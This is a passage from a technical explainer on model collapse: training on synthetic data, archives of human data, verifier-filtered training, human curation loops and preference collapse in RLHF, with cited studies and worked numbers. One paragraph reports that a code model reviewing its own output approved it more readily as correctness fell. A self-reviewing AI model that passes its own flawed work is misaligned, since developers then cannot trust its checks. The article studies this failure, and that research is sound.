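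A small test with diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, mostly agreed with the theory. Image quality rose above its starting level whenever new real photographs kept arriving, and only then. But when the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, although the theory predicts that it would continue. Using the normal distribution may make the theory too optimistic here, because every generation can then represent the true distribution exactly.

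The analysis fits scraped web text better than feedback. A company that pays people to compare answers knows where the comparisons came from and can give them more weight than a model's judgements. The 32-fold and $10^{15}$-fold penalties then don't apply, provided the raters didn't use AI. If some did, the true human share is lower than the company believes. The theorem also assumes that every human sample comes from the same fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover archives that go out of date.

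### A single outside data point

A much smaller human contribution seems to be enough in a result that attracted press attention in 2026. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied exponential families, a group of standard distributions that includes the Poisson and the normal. The version published in *Physical Review Letters* has a fourth author, Giovanni di Sarra, according to ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where Marsili works. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* presented the finding as a principle that would help prevent collapse in future AI systems.

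Each round of this loop trains on $M$ samples from the current model plus $m$ samples from outside, without accumulating data from earlier rounds. Jangjoo and colleagues show that with $m=0$, the models collapse through the same kind of random drift that removes rare items from a closed chain. But with just one outside sample in every round ($m=1$), the models they tested did not collapse, even when $M$ was enormous.

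One outside point can counter the sampling error from a billion synthetic ones because increasing the number of synthetic samples, $M$, weakens both effects. The outside point pulls the model towards its source with a strength proportional to $1/M$. Sampling error moves the model at random, with a variance also proportional to $1/M$. With a billion synthetic samples, the model moves very slowly, but the balance between the two effects stays the same.

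Avoiding collapse in this sense is a modest achievement, because the model's estimates keep fluctuating around the truth instead of converging to it. In the Poisson example, where the model learns an average count $\vartheta_0$, the formula of Jangjoo and colleagues implies that the estimates have the right mean and a variance of $\vartheta_0/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of human data points per round. An ordinary estimate from $k$ human observations has a variance of $\vartheta_0/k$. A model that gets one human data point a round is therefore about as accurate as one trained on two human data points in total, regardless of how much synthetic data it is also trained on.

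The outlook for variety is also poor. If a model copies the frequencies of a very large number of equally rare items and receives $m$ outside points a round, the chance that two random outputs are identical is roughly $1/(1+2m)$, by a standard result from population genetics. With one outside point a round, that chance is about one in three, compared with one in a million for a true distribution of a million items. At any given moment a few items make up most of the output, although the loop doesn't settle permanently on a single one.

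Jangjoo and colleagues also found that a prior, an assumption built into the training method about which parameters are plausible, can prevent collapse with no outside data at all. In their formula for this case, the model's long-run behaviour depends only on the prior, not on the data it started from. This is a reason not to treat stability as evidence that a system still reflects what people know or want. In the Poisson example, the prior they tried did not stop the model from collapsing to zero.

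Scientific Frontline's *Stopping AI Model Collapse and Data Cannibalism* (2026) reports evidence of a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the researchers hope to test larger models. Until someone does, the result supports the claim that small human contributions can have lasting effects more strongly than the claim that one contribution is enough.

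### When a little synthetic data does lasting harm

Dohmatob and colleagues seem to contradict this argument in *Strong Model Collapse*. They find that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. They conclude from a regression problem that developers would have to remove all but a vanishing proportion of the synthetic data.

In their problem, real data follow one rule and synthetic data follow a slightly different one. As the dataset grows, random errors average out, and the fitted rule approaches a weighted mixture of the two. If a share $p$ of the data is synthetic, the fitted rule is off by $p$ times the difference between the real and synthetic rules, which adds $p^2$ times the squared difference to the error. More data in the same proportions can't reduce this added error. "Strong" refers to that persistence, not to the size of the error, which may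 be tiny. With 1 per cent synthetic data, it is one ten-thousandth of the error that a model trained only on synthetic data would have.

Dohmatob and colleagues contradict Turgeman and Tirer because the two papers make different assumptions about the synthetic data. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, fresh human data improve each model, so later synthetic samples are closer to the truth. Dohmatob and colleagues study a single round of training on synthetic data with a fixed flaw. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the errors of AI systems are random and partly cancel, or are systematic and repeated in each generation.

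Systematic errors weaken the case for the archive considerably. Suppose that people prefer answers of 100 words, and that every model's answers average five words longer than those in its training data. Under accumulation with equal batches, the average in the training pool rises by $5/2$ words, then $5/3$, then $5/4$, and so on without limit. It is about 10 words too high after ten batches and 21 after a hundred. The $\pi^2/6$ ceiling doesn't apply, because it covers only errors that average zero.

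Fresh human data would stop the rise, but a small share would stop it only after it had gone much further. The pool would eventually settle at 45 words too long if people supplied a tenth of each new batch, and at five words too long if they supplied half. Models might well err in a consistent direction on preferences for length, politeness or tone, so the assumption that their errors have no consistent direction is among the least safe to carry over to human input.

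*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) analyzes accumulation under maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. If the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and some other standard conditions hold, every generation stays close to the truth with high probability, even as the human share of the pool approaches zero. The batches must grow with the number of generations, but only very slowly. This goes beyond Dey and Donoho's result, which fixes the number of generations and then lets the batches become infinitely large.

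Without smoothness, accumulation can fail almost at once. In one of Barzilai and Shamir's counterexamples, the true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits them very well but gives a tiny probability, on the order of $1/n$, to values between 2 and 3. When it generates $n$ samples, there is a fixed chance that at least one lands there, however large $n$ is. The second model can then place an extremely narrow spike on that stray value, making it so probable that it outweighs a worse fit to everything else, including all the original data. This leaves the second model far from the true distribution.

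In another construction, the same family of distributions collapses for every batch size, after a number of rounds that can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. Barzilai and Shamir call these examples artificial. They believe neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately, and that a counterexample without abrupt jumps is unlikely. The examples disprove the claim that keeping the original data always prevents collapse, but they give little reason to expect sudden failure in practice.

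### Three standards of success

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides define success differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues require that the error doesn't grow without limit. Turgeman and Tirer ask whether the model eventually reaches the truth. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* uses a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data.

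By the tenth generation of accumulation, the pool is ten times the size of the original dataset, and the model's error variance is 55 per cent higher than the first model's. If all ten batches had come from people, the variance would have fallen to a tenth of the first model's. The accumulated pool therefore produces more than 15 times the error variance of the same amount of human data.

For the normal distribution, with equal batches and only random errors, the results compare as follows.

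| Data used in each generation | Error stays bounded | Model reaches the truth | About as good as the same amount of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | No | No | No |
| Archive plus all synthetic data | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with a fresh human share falling as $1/\sqrt{t}$ | Yes | No | No |
| The same, with a fresh human share falling as $1/\ln t$ | Yes | Yes | No |
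| The same, with a constant fresh human share below half | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same, with a constant fresh human share above half | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to a constant factor |

The standards also differ in how much human data they require. A good archive is enough to keep the error bounded, even if nobody contributes again. Reaching the truth requires a continuing supply of human data that doesn't thin out too quickly. If human and machine text aren't labeled, matching human data requires people to produce more than half of all new material, which is hard if machines can write faster than they can. Reliable labels would relax that requirement, because a developer could then learn from the human part alone.

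## The case that outside checks can replace human data

The remedies considered so far all draw on people, through an archive or through new data. Better algorithms don't change this. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that standard training on unlabelled examples can stall when more than half of them are synthetic, and that other algorithms can still learn the correct rule if computation is unlimited. But their setting assumes that human examples keep arriving. The third position on model collapse drops that assumption. Its supporters attribute collapse to a training loop that receives no new information, and argue that a verifier, such as a proof checker or a program test, can supply that information in place of people.

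### What a check adds

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, extend the data-processing inequality from closed chains to loops that receive an outside signal $S$, such as the verdict of a program test. If $X$ is what the model should learn and $Z_t$ is the model after $t$ rounds, then

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t).$$

Here $I(X;Z_t)$ is the information the model contains about $X$, and the last term is the information the signal adds, which is zero in a closed chain. With a signal, the next model can contain more information about $X$ than the current one, though the inequality doesn't guarantee that it will.

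Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of a set of equations, and a program checks each answer by substituting it back into the equation. Nobody has to know the solutions in advance. The program discards the wrong answers, and the next model trains on the rest. Each verdict carries about 0.88 bits of information when 30 per cent of the answers are right, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are right, because the verdict is then almost entirely predictable. If the model never finds a right answer, the verdicts carry no information. Checks therefore help most with problems the model solves some of the time, and developers have to find harder problems as it improves.

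*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) measured how much better a model can be at producing right answers than at picking them out. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. Its default answer was within 1 per cent of the truth for 20 per cent of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60 per cent of the matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19 per cent. An outside check could therefore find right answers for about three times as many matrices as the model could alone.

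### How reliable the check must be

A verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that a share $p$ of the model's answers is wrong, and that the verifier accepts right answers with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the accepted set if $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which is the same as

$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

Feng and colleagues proved that for a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data, the outcome depends entirely on whether the share of wrong labels, before any checking, is below or above a threshold. Below it, the trained classifier matches the best possible one, and above it, the classifier learns the opposite of the correct rule. Without a check, the threshold is one half. If a verifier accepts 90 per cent of right labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones, the threshold rises to 75 per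 cent.

With realistic amounts of data, the change is gradual. In the eigenvalue task, the team trained new models on up to 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times as many as the original model had seen. The new model was worse than the original when the examples weren't checked, but a perfect check nearly doubled accuracy. The new models began to beat the original at a threshold of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that accepts every right answer and just over half of the wrong ones.

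Feng and colleagues also tested news summaries, where no program can decide whether an answer is right. They tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of articles with professionally written summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and kept the best eighth of its summaries. A model trained on these did better than one trained on all the human summaries. However, the verifier chose the summaries that shared the most words with the human ones, so it still needed the human data that it seemed to replace. The test also used the same measure of word overlap.

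When Feng and colleagues used the newer Llama 3 as the verifier, the results were about as good as with random selection, although Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, the model it was checking. Llama 2 did better when it selected from its own output. They explain that a verifier's value depends on how its errors relate to the generator's, so a stronger model isn't automatically a better verifier. They also note that Llama 2 had new human-written articles to work from, so its loop was not closed.

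### Outside answers that are mostly wrong

Checks can also make poor outside data useful. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, studied a loop with a fixed set of problems and an exact test of whether an answer is right. In each round:

1. The model attempts every problem several times.
2. The test keeps the right answers.
3. An outside source, such as a group of people, answers the problems that the model failed. Only a share $\beta$ of these answers has to be right, and nobody marks which ones are.
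4. The next model trains on everything accumulated so far.

The outside source solves at least a share $\beta$ of the remaining problems in each round. A model trained on one of the source's right answers will sometimes reproduce it, and the test will then keep it. The set of unsolved problems shrinks until the model answers almost all the problems correctly. If 10 per cent of the outside answers are right, the theorem guarantees 99 per cent accuracy after 74 rounds, with high probability. For 7,000 problems, this takes about 175 attempts at each problem in every round.

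The demanding assumption is that $\beta$ never falls, even when only the hardest problems are left. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people working unaided would probably get far fewer of those right, but suggest that people could keep $\beta$ from falling by correcting the model's near misses. The theorem also assumes that each model fits its training data perfectly, and it covers only the problems in the set.

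The team tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, using school mathematics problems and short programming tasks. Another copy of Gemma served as the outside source, and they controlled how many of its answers were right.

| Training | New mathematics problems solved | New programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| One round on human-written solutions | 36.9% | 25.8% |
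| Five rounds on the model's own answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Five rounds on its own right answers only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| The same, plus outside answers to failed problems | 44.6% | 32.8% |

Training on unchecked output made the model worse, as the theory of collapse predicts. Training on checked output worked as well as training on human-written solutions in mathematics, and better in programming, where there were only 374 training tasks. People still wrote the problems, reference answers and program tests. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for replacing human-written solutions, which take people a long time to write, than for removing people from the process.

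### When the check is biased or too narrow

The threshold for a useful verifier applies to a single round, but small biases matter more over many rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for a linear regression problem that repeated filtering pulls the model towards whatever the verifier treats as correct. A stricter verifier gets the model there sooner but doesn't change where it ends up.

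Suppose people prefer answers of 100 words, the model writes 90, and the verifier favours 105. If each round removes a fifth of the distance between the model and the verifier, the model reaches 100 words after about five rounds and then continues towards 105. A developer who stopped after five rounds would report a success, but further rounds would undo part of the gain.

Yi and colleagues found early gains followed by a plateau when they repeatedly trained a model on its own images of handwritten digits. They started with 500 real images and, in each round, kept the tenth of the output that a verifier judged most realistic. After 40 rounds the model was nearly as good as one trained on 60,000 real images. But the best verifier had trained on those 60,000 images, so real data reached the model indirectly through the verifier. Weaker verifiers, trained on fewer images, led to an earlier plateau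 or even a decline.

Making the check stricter doesn't always help. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that the effect depends on how much the model's answers vary. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time, a strict check mostly keeps questions the model already answers well, so the next model learns little. If the answers vary widely, the check can select those that happen to be close to the truth. In that case, halving the permitted error reduces the squared error inherited from the old model about sixteenfold, but also halves the number of accepted answers. When Sheen and Zhou updated only some of the model's parameters, its error first fell and then rose as the check became stricter.

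A check can also test the wrong property. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly trained programming models on their own code, using 5,000 samples a round. Some runs had no review, some used fixed outside checks, such as whether the code compiled, and some had the model review its own work. Every version ended up worse than it started. The outside checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but a program can run and still do the wrong thing. Self-review sometimes looked good early on. In the clearest failure, the model approved its code more and more readily as the code became less correct, and a review that approves everything has no effect on the training data.

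Self-review can also become too strict. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts while the answers it assessed stayed the same, and it came to reject nearly all of them. They conclude that a judge must not change along with the model it judges. Random mistakes are less harmful. In another experiment, a judge scored each of 1,000 answers 16 times against a list of requirements, and its verdicts were fully consistent for only 24 per cent. Training with this judge still worked well, because errors in different directions largely cancelled out.

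### Checked training in current systems

Developers use checks most directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, and a program compares its final answers with a known solution or runs its code against tests. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so a right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way, and also rewarded it for presenting answers in the required format.

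Outside checks also let systems go beyond human examples. A chess program can learn by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won. Li and colleagues point to SATLUTION (2025), in which language models propose changes to programs that solve logic problems and benchmarks select the best versions. Some of the resulting programs outperformed the human-designed winners of a leading competition. An archive of earlier programs could not have shown which of the new ones were better.

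Checks can also reduce how much training data a system needs. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares models trained on recorded attempts at computer tasks, with and without the attempts that failed a check. For the harder type of task, removing the failed attempts halved the data and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. For the other type, it cut the data by more than a quarter and raised the score only from 56.0 to 56.4. The larger gain is about the size of the variation reported for each score, so the reduction in data is clearer than the improvement in scores. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that the quality of the check limits how far a model can improve. It ranks running code and checking proofs highest, trained judges lower, and a model's own confidence lowest.

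When a model rewrites human text to make more training data, such as by turning an encyclopaedia article into questions and answers, the facts still come from the original text. The new text may be easier to learn from, but a program can't verify most of its sentences. A stronger model can also write training text that gives a weaker one new information, although much of that information originally came from people.

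Language models have kept improving while developers have used more synthetic data. This is good evidence that synthetic data don't inevitably ruin a model, but it doesn't show what prevented the damage. Developers keep most of their training mixtures secret, so outsiders can't separate the effect of checks from that of new human data, larger models or more computing power. Progress is also easiest to measure in mathematics and programming, where good checks exist. A model could improve at both while losing rare facts or serving a minority of its users less well.

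### Whether checked training narrows the range of solutions

A check that accepts every right answer does not favor one over another. If a model solves a problem by a common method nine times as often as by a rare one, filtering leaves that ratio unchanged on average. The rare method can still disappear by chance, as rare items do in any closed chain, and the check doesn't restore a solution that the model no longer produces.

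Reinforcement learning can make a model favour an already common method even more. In a simple model with a separate adjustable score for each solution, if one method appears nine times as often as another, its score rises nine times as fast. Its lead therefore grows even though both methods earn the same reward. Large language models share parameters between solutions, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in practice.

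Amin and colleagues found evidence on both sides. They measured how often Gemma solved its training problems in one attempt and how often it solved them at least once in several attempts. The second figure gives some idea of the range of problems the model can solve.

| Training | Programming, 1 attempt | Programming, 32 attempts | Mathematics, 1 attempt | Mathematics, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
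| None beyond the original model | 22.7% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 62.6% |
| Own right answers only | 62.6% | 69.0% | 49.7% | 72.8% |
| The same, plus outside answers | 69.0% | 84.0% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

In programming, filtering nearly tripled the success rate for a single attempt but barely changed the rate for 32 attempts. The model had become much more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do. In mathematics, filtering alone also let the model solve more problems, and adding outside answers increased the range of problems it could solve in both subjects. These figures count only solved problems, so a model could score well while always using the same method.

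Yi and colleagues found more direct signs of narrowing in their images of digits. Their verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were hard for the model to generate. The team had to select the best images of each digit separately to keep easy digits from dominating the training set. A developer can set quotas like these for ten known digits, but not for a minority preference that nobody has identified.

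### Checkable facts and preferences

A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but not which theorem people want proved. Under the inequality from Li and colleagues, whether a loop is closed to new information depends on what $X$ represents. The checker's verdicts can add information if $X$ is the set of valid proofs, but if $X$ is what people want, they add none unless the choice of theorems or rules already reflects human wishes.

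Most practical tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that depend on what a person wants. Suppose someone asks for a program to sort a list of customers. A test can confirm that the list is in alphabetical order, but the program is still wrong if the person wanted the most recent customers first. Whoever writes the test has to ask which order the person wants, or guess. Checking facts about the world doesn't always require people, since a thermometer can verify a temperature, but no program can find out from text alone whether a local festival took place.

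For open-ended writing, creative work and difficult judgements about safety, Li and colleagues expect developers to rely on human guidelines or on AI judges, which may drift along with the model. Whether people choose among outputs themselves or an AI judge applies preferences it has learned from them, the information about preferences comes from people. Developers can write some preferences as rules, such as a 200-word limit, which a program can then apply to millions of answers. But a rule records what people wanted when they wrote it. It has to stay fixed to keep the training stable, so if users come to prefer longer answers, the program will keep rejecting them until somebody changes the rule.

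## What happens when people choose which AI outputs are reused

People's choices among AI outputs reflect what they currently want, whereas a written rule goes out of date. People often make these choices without intending to train a model. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The dataset JourneyDB consists of these enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from AI-generated images that people selected. If this kind of selection, known as curation, can keep models from degrading as they train on AI outputs, people could stop producing material for AI systems and only choose among the outputs.

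### How repeated choices change a model

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop ends up. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model generates $K$ outputs.
2. A person picks one of them. The chance of picking output $k$ is $e^{r(x_k)}/\sum_j e^{r(x_j)}$, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to $K$.
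3. The next model trains on the picks.

The reward $r(x)$ measures how much people like output $x$. Nobody has to write it down, and the next model never sees the rejected outputs. When $K$ is very large, the probability of each output changes from one round to the next as follows:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

The denominator is the average of $e^r$ over the current model's outputs, so anything people like more than average becomes more common.

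Suppose a model writes 60 per cent of its texts in style A and 40 per cent in style B, and that $e^r$ is 1.5 times as large for A. Someone who sees one text in each style then has a mild preference for A, picking it 60 per cent of the time. With large $K$, the ratio of A to B starts at 1.5 and grows by a factor of 1.5 every round. After ten rounds it is $1.5^{11}$, or about 86, and B's share is about 1 per cent. Offering fewer options slows B's decline but doesn't stop it.

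| Rounds | B's share, 2 options | B's share, 4 options | B's share, very many options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| 5 | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 7% | 3% | 1% |

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^r$ rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of $e^r$. The average approaches the highest value that the first model could reach, and the variance falls to zero. In the limit, the loop produces only the outputs people like most, in the same relative proportions as the first model did. If people liked A and B equally, the two would keep their original shares of 60 and 40 per cent.

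The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution, so there is no sampling error. B disappears only because people keep choosing A. This process differs from the random drift in a loop without selection, and larger samples would not prevent B's loss.

Human choice therefore preserves the quality of AI outputs much better than their variety. A reader offered a sensible alternative would have rejected the list of jackrabbits in the OPT-125m experiment, but choosing among outputs can't restore something that is missing from all of them.

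The large-$K$ loop is also equivalent to a form of preference tuning. Developers usually tune a model to maximise reward $r$ minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$. Ten rounds of picks multiply it by $e^{10r}$, which is equivalent to tuning once with $\beta = 0.1$, and a hundred rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.01$. By repeatedly training on popular outputs, a developer could get the effect of a much weaker penalty than they would ever choose on purpose.

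Mixing in original data stops B's decline. In the example with very many options, B settles at about 32 per cent if half of each training set is original data, and at about 11 per cent if a tenth is. It doesn't return to 40 per cent, because the picks keep pulling the model towards A. The original data can come from an archive, so preserving some of B doesn't require anyone to write new texts in that style.

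Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 photographs, using an image classifier in place of people to choose the outputs. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When selection favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When selection favoured any image that the classifier could label confidently, the categories still became increasingly unequal because some are easier to recognise, even though none was meant to have an advantage. In a run where two thirds of the training data were real, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

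### When people want different things

In the example above, everybody mildly prefers A. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of people always want A and 40 per cent always want B. If each person compares one text in each style, A again wins 60 per cent of the time. Both populations produce the same pairwise results when pooled across people, so a loop that offers two options eliminates B in exactly the same way. With more than two options, the outcomes differ.

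| Options per choice | Long-run share of B if everyone mildly prefers A | Long-run share of B if 40% always want B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 0% | 32% |
| Very many | 0% | 40% |

People who want style B can choose it only if at least one of the $K$ pictures they are shown is in that style. When B is rare, the chance of seeing it is about $K$ times its share, so its share rises only if more than $1/K$ of people want it. The number of pictures shown could therefore determine which styles survive. With four pictures, a committed minority of 30 per cent can sustain its style, but one of 20 per cent can't.

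B's share also depends on how strongly people prefer one style. Suppose the 40 per cent like B only as mildly as the others like A, with each group giving its own style 1.5 times the weight of the other. Even with very many options, B then falls to about 28 per cent after ten rounds and 6 per cent after a hundred. If each group prefers its own style by four to one, B settles at a third.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from different assumptions. They treated disagreement as random noise that affects each option separately, so a person who likes one text in a given style is no more likely to like another in that style. The outputs with the highest average appeal then displace the rest, however many options people see. Two equally appealing styles both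 survive indefinitely, but if one becomes even slightly more appealing, the other disappears.

Zhao and colleagues proved that original data can remove this fragility. If it makes up more than $1-1/K$ of each training set, where $K$ is the number of options, the loop converges to a single outcome, and small changes in what people like cause only small changes in that outcome. The threshold is 50 per cent for two options and 75 per cent for four, though a smaller share may be enough in practice.

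Developers also choose which outputs are reused. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025), a model's owner first selects outputs for training, and then the public selects from what the trained model produces. If both sides like some of the same outputs best, only those remain after many rounds. Otherwise, Falahati and colleagues conclude, the owner determines which outputs remain possible, and the public can only choose among them. This result depends on how the public's picks re-enter training. If both selections applied in full in every round with very many options, their weights would multiply, and the outputs with the highest combined reward would remain.

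Asking for a style may protect minority tastes better than picking among outputs does. The theorem describes outputs that compete for the same request. If people who like style B ask for it by name, their texts no longer compete with texts in style A, and the model has to remain able to write both. The request then provides a human signal that the choice among outputs doesn't.

### Careless and corrupted choices

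Some picks don't reflect what users want, because people click carelessly and a few may deliberately choose bad outputs. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) studied a loop in which a share $\phi$ of the picks follows a different reward from the genuine users' reward. In their analysis, genuine picks raise the users' average reward in proportion to the reward's variance. The effect of the other picks depends on the covariance between the two rewards, which is positive if both groups tend to like the same outputs.

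If the covariance stays positive, the users' average reward still approaches its maximum, even if many picks are imperfect, as long as they tend to favour outputs with higher reward. If the covariance is negative, the reward may oscillate or move away from the maximum. Entirely random picks have no covariance with anything and only slow the process. In the first example, if 40 per cent of picks were random, B would fall to about 6 per cent after ten rounds instead of 1 per cent.

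Adding original data doesn't restore the guarantee, because a developer can't use an archive of what people once produced to tell which of today's picks are genuine.

The equations are the same whether a minority picks B to sabotage the loop or because its members like B. A developer who tried to protect the loop by discarding choices that disagree with the majority would also discard the minority's sincere preferences, and the measured reward would go up.

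### When models train on each other's outputs

The results so far concern one model that learns from its own outputs. A model trained on web data also learns from text and images that other models produced and that other people selected for their own purposes. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analysed two such models. Each trains on real data, unselected synthetic data and synthetic data that people have selected. Some of the synthetic data come from the other model. The paper defines a model's alignment as the average reward of its outputs under its own users' preferences.

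With enough real data in every round, both models settle at a stable point. Giving one model more human-picked data improves alignment at that point in an isolated loop, but can make it worse when two models are connected, even if the picks point in a direction that users like.

Suppose, for example, that a text model captions pictures and an image model makes pictures from captions. People pick detailed captions, which adds one point of detail to the next captions but lowers their accuracy by one point. Half of any loss of accuracy carries over to the next round through the pictures, so the loss builds up to two points. Each lost point of accuracy also removes 0.8 points of detail, because muddled pictures leave less to describe. Detail ends up at $1 - 0.8\times 2 = -0.6$, lower than if nobody had picked anything.

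Zhang, Wei and Zhang give a numerical example of the same kind, but its models influence each other so strongly that repeated retraining would move away from the stable point. The captions above converge, so the reversal doesn't depend on that instability. In general, more curation helps if the picks point closely enough in the direction that improves alignment. The more the link between the models distorts that direction, the closer the picks need to be.

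The main experiment used two image models trained on CIFAR-10. In place of human users, a formula gave higher scores to warm colours for one model and to cool colours for the other. In each round, half of the 8,000 training images were real and half were selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images for the warm model.

Extra images from the cool model improved the warm model's alignment when they made up no more than 30 per cent of its synthetic data. In a setting with a larger share, they reduced it, because more of the selected data came from a model that served the opposite taste. The cool model's alignment also tended to fall when all its selected images came from the warm model.

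In a test with language models, selection failed in a less obvious way. One small model learned to summarise long articles and another to paraphrase short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Selection improved each model's scores on the other's kind of text but hardly changed its scores on the task it was meant to do.

The theory assumes a well-behaved loss function that large neural networks don't have, and it covers two models instead of the thousands whose output is now online. But it weakens a common argument for human involvement, that more human choices automatically make AI systems better aligned. A developer also needs to know who made the choices and what qualities they were selecting for.

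### Evidence from preference tuning

Nobody has run the curated loop on a leading language model for ten generations, but preference tuning applies the same kind of selection within one generation. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe what they call preference collapse, in which a tuned model practically ignores minority preferences. The earlier example of short and long answers was a case of this. If tuning simply maximises reward, preference collapse happens even when people's preferences are split 51 to 49.

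The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this extreme but biases the tuned model towards the starting model's answers. With $\beta=1$, the tuned model's odds between two answers are the starting model's odds multiplied by the odds from people's preferences. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer B, but the starting model gives answer A 99 times as often. The tuned model then gives B only about 2 per cent of the time, because the majority's preference is outweighed by probabilities the starting model learned from text before anyone was asked. The bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

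When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama 2 and with a larger version of OPT, the starting models often gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward models were much less lopsided. These figures may exaggerate the loss of opinions. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, and two answers can express the same view in different words, so a low probability for one answer doesn't mean the model has lost the view behind it.

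The bias comes from the tuning objective, so developers can reduce it without collecting more human data. Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied answers, which in theory makes the model's probabilities match people's preferences. Their first version made the smaller model write nonsense. A modified version reduced the mismatch between the model and the reward model by 29 per cent for Llama 2 and 41 per cent for OPT, but a large part of it remained.

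Better tuning can't correct a bias in the choices themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically favour familiar, conventional text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset that human raters had judged equally correct, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability an untuned language model assigned to it. Raters gave more typical answers higher ratings for helpfulness. The estimated weight of typicality in the ratings was 0.57 using one untuned model and 0.65 using another.

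When several answers are equally good, preference tuning with such a bias raises the starting model's probabilities for them to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$ and then rescales them to add up to one. If the untuned model tells two equally good jokes 60 and 40 per cent of the time and $\alpha=0.57$, the second joke falls to 35 per cent with $\beta=1$ and to 6 per cent with $\beta=0.1$. By the equivalence above, ten rounds of picks would have the same effect as tuning with $\beta=0.1$. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average probability per token, while the formula applies to whole answers. Equally correct answers can also differ in other ways, and raters may have preferred some typical answers because they were clearer.

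At least some of the lost variety is still in the model. When *Verbalized Sampling* asked models for several answers along with their probabilities, instead of a single answer, the variety of their creative writing increased by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A user who knows this technique can get the unusual jokes. A later model that trains on the ordinary outputs doesn't get them, so it can lose variety that the earlier model still had.

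Researchers disagree about how much of the narrowing is due to raters. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which tuning on preferences reduced variety but tuning on examples did not. It also cites a study that traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data, which suggests that examples can also cause narrowing. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the narrowing to training models to follow instructions. When the models in that study had to choose evenly among several options, more than 94 per cent of their replies named the same one. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for some tasks, so narrowing is not inevitable.

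### What would settle whether choices are enough

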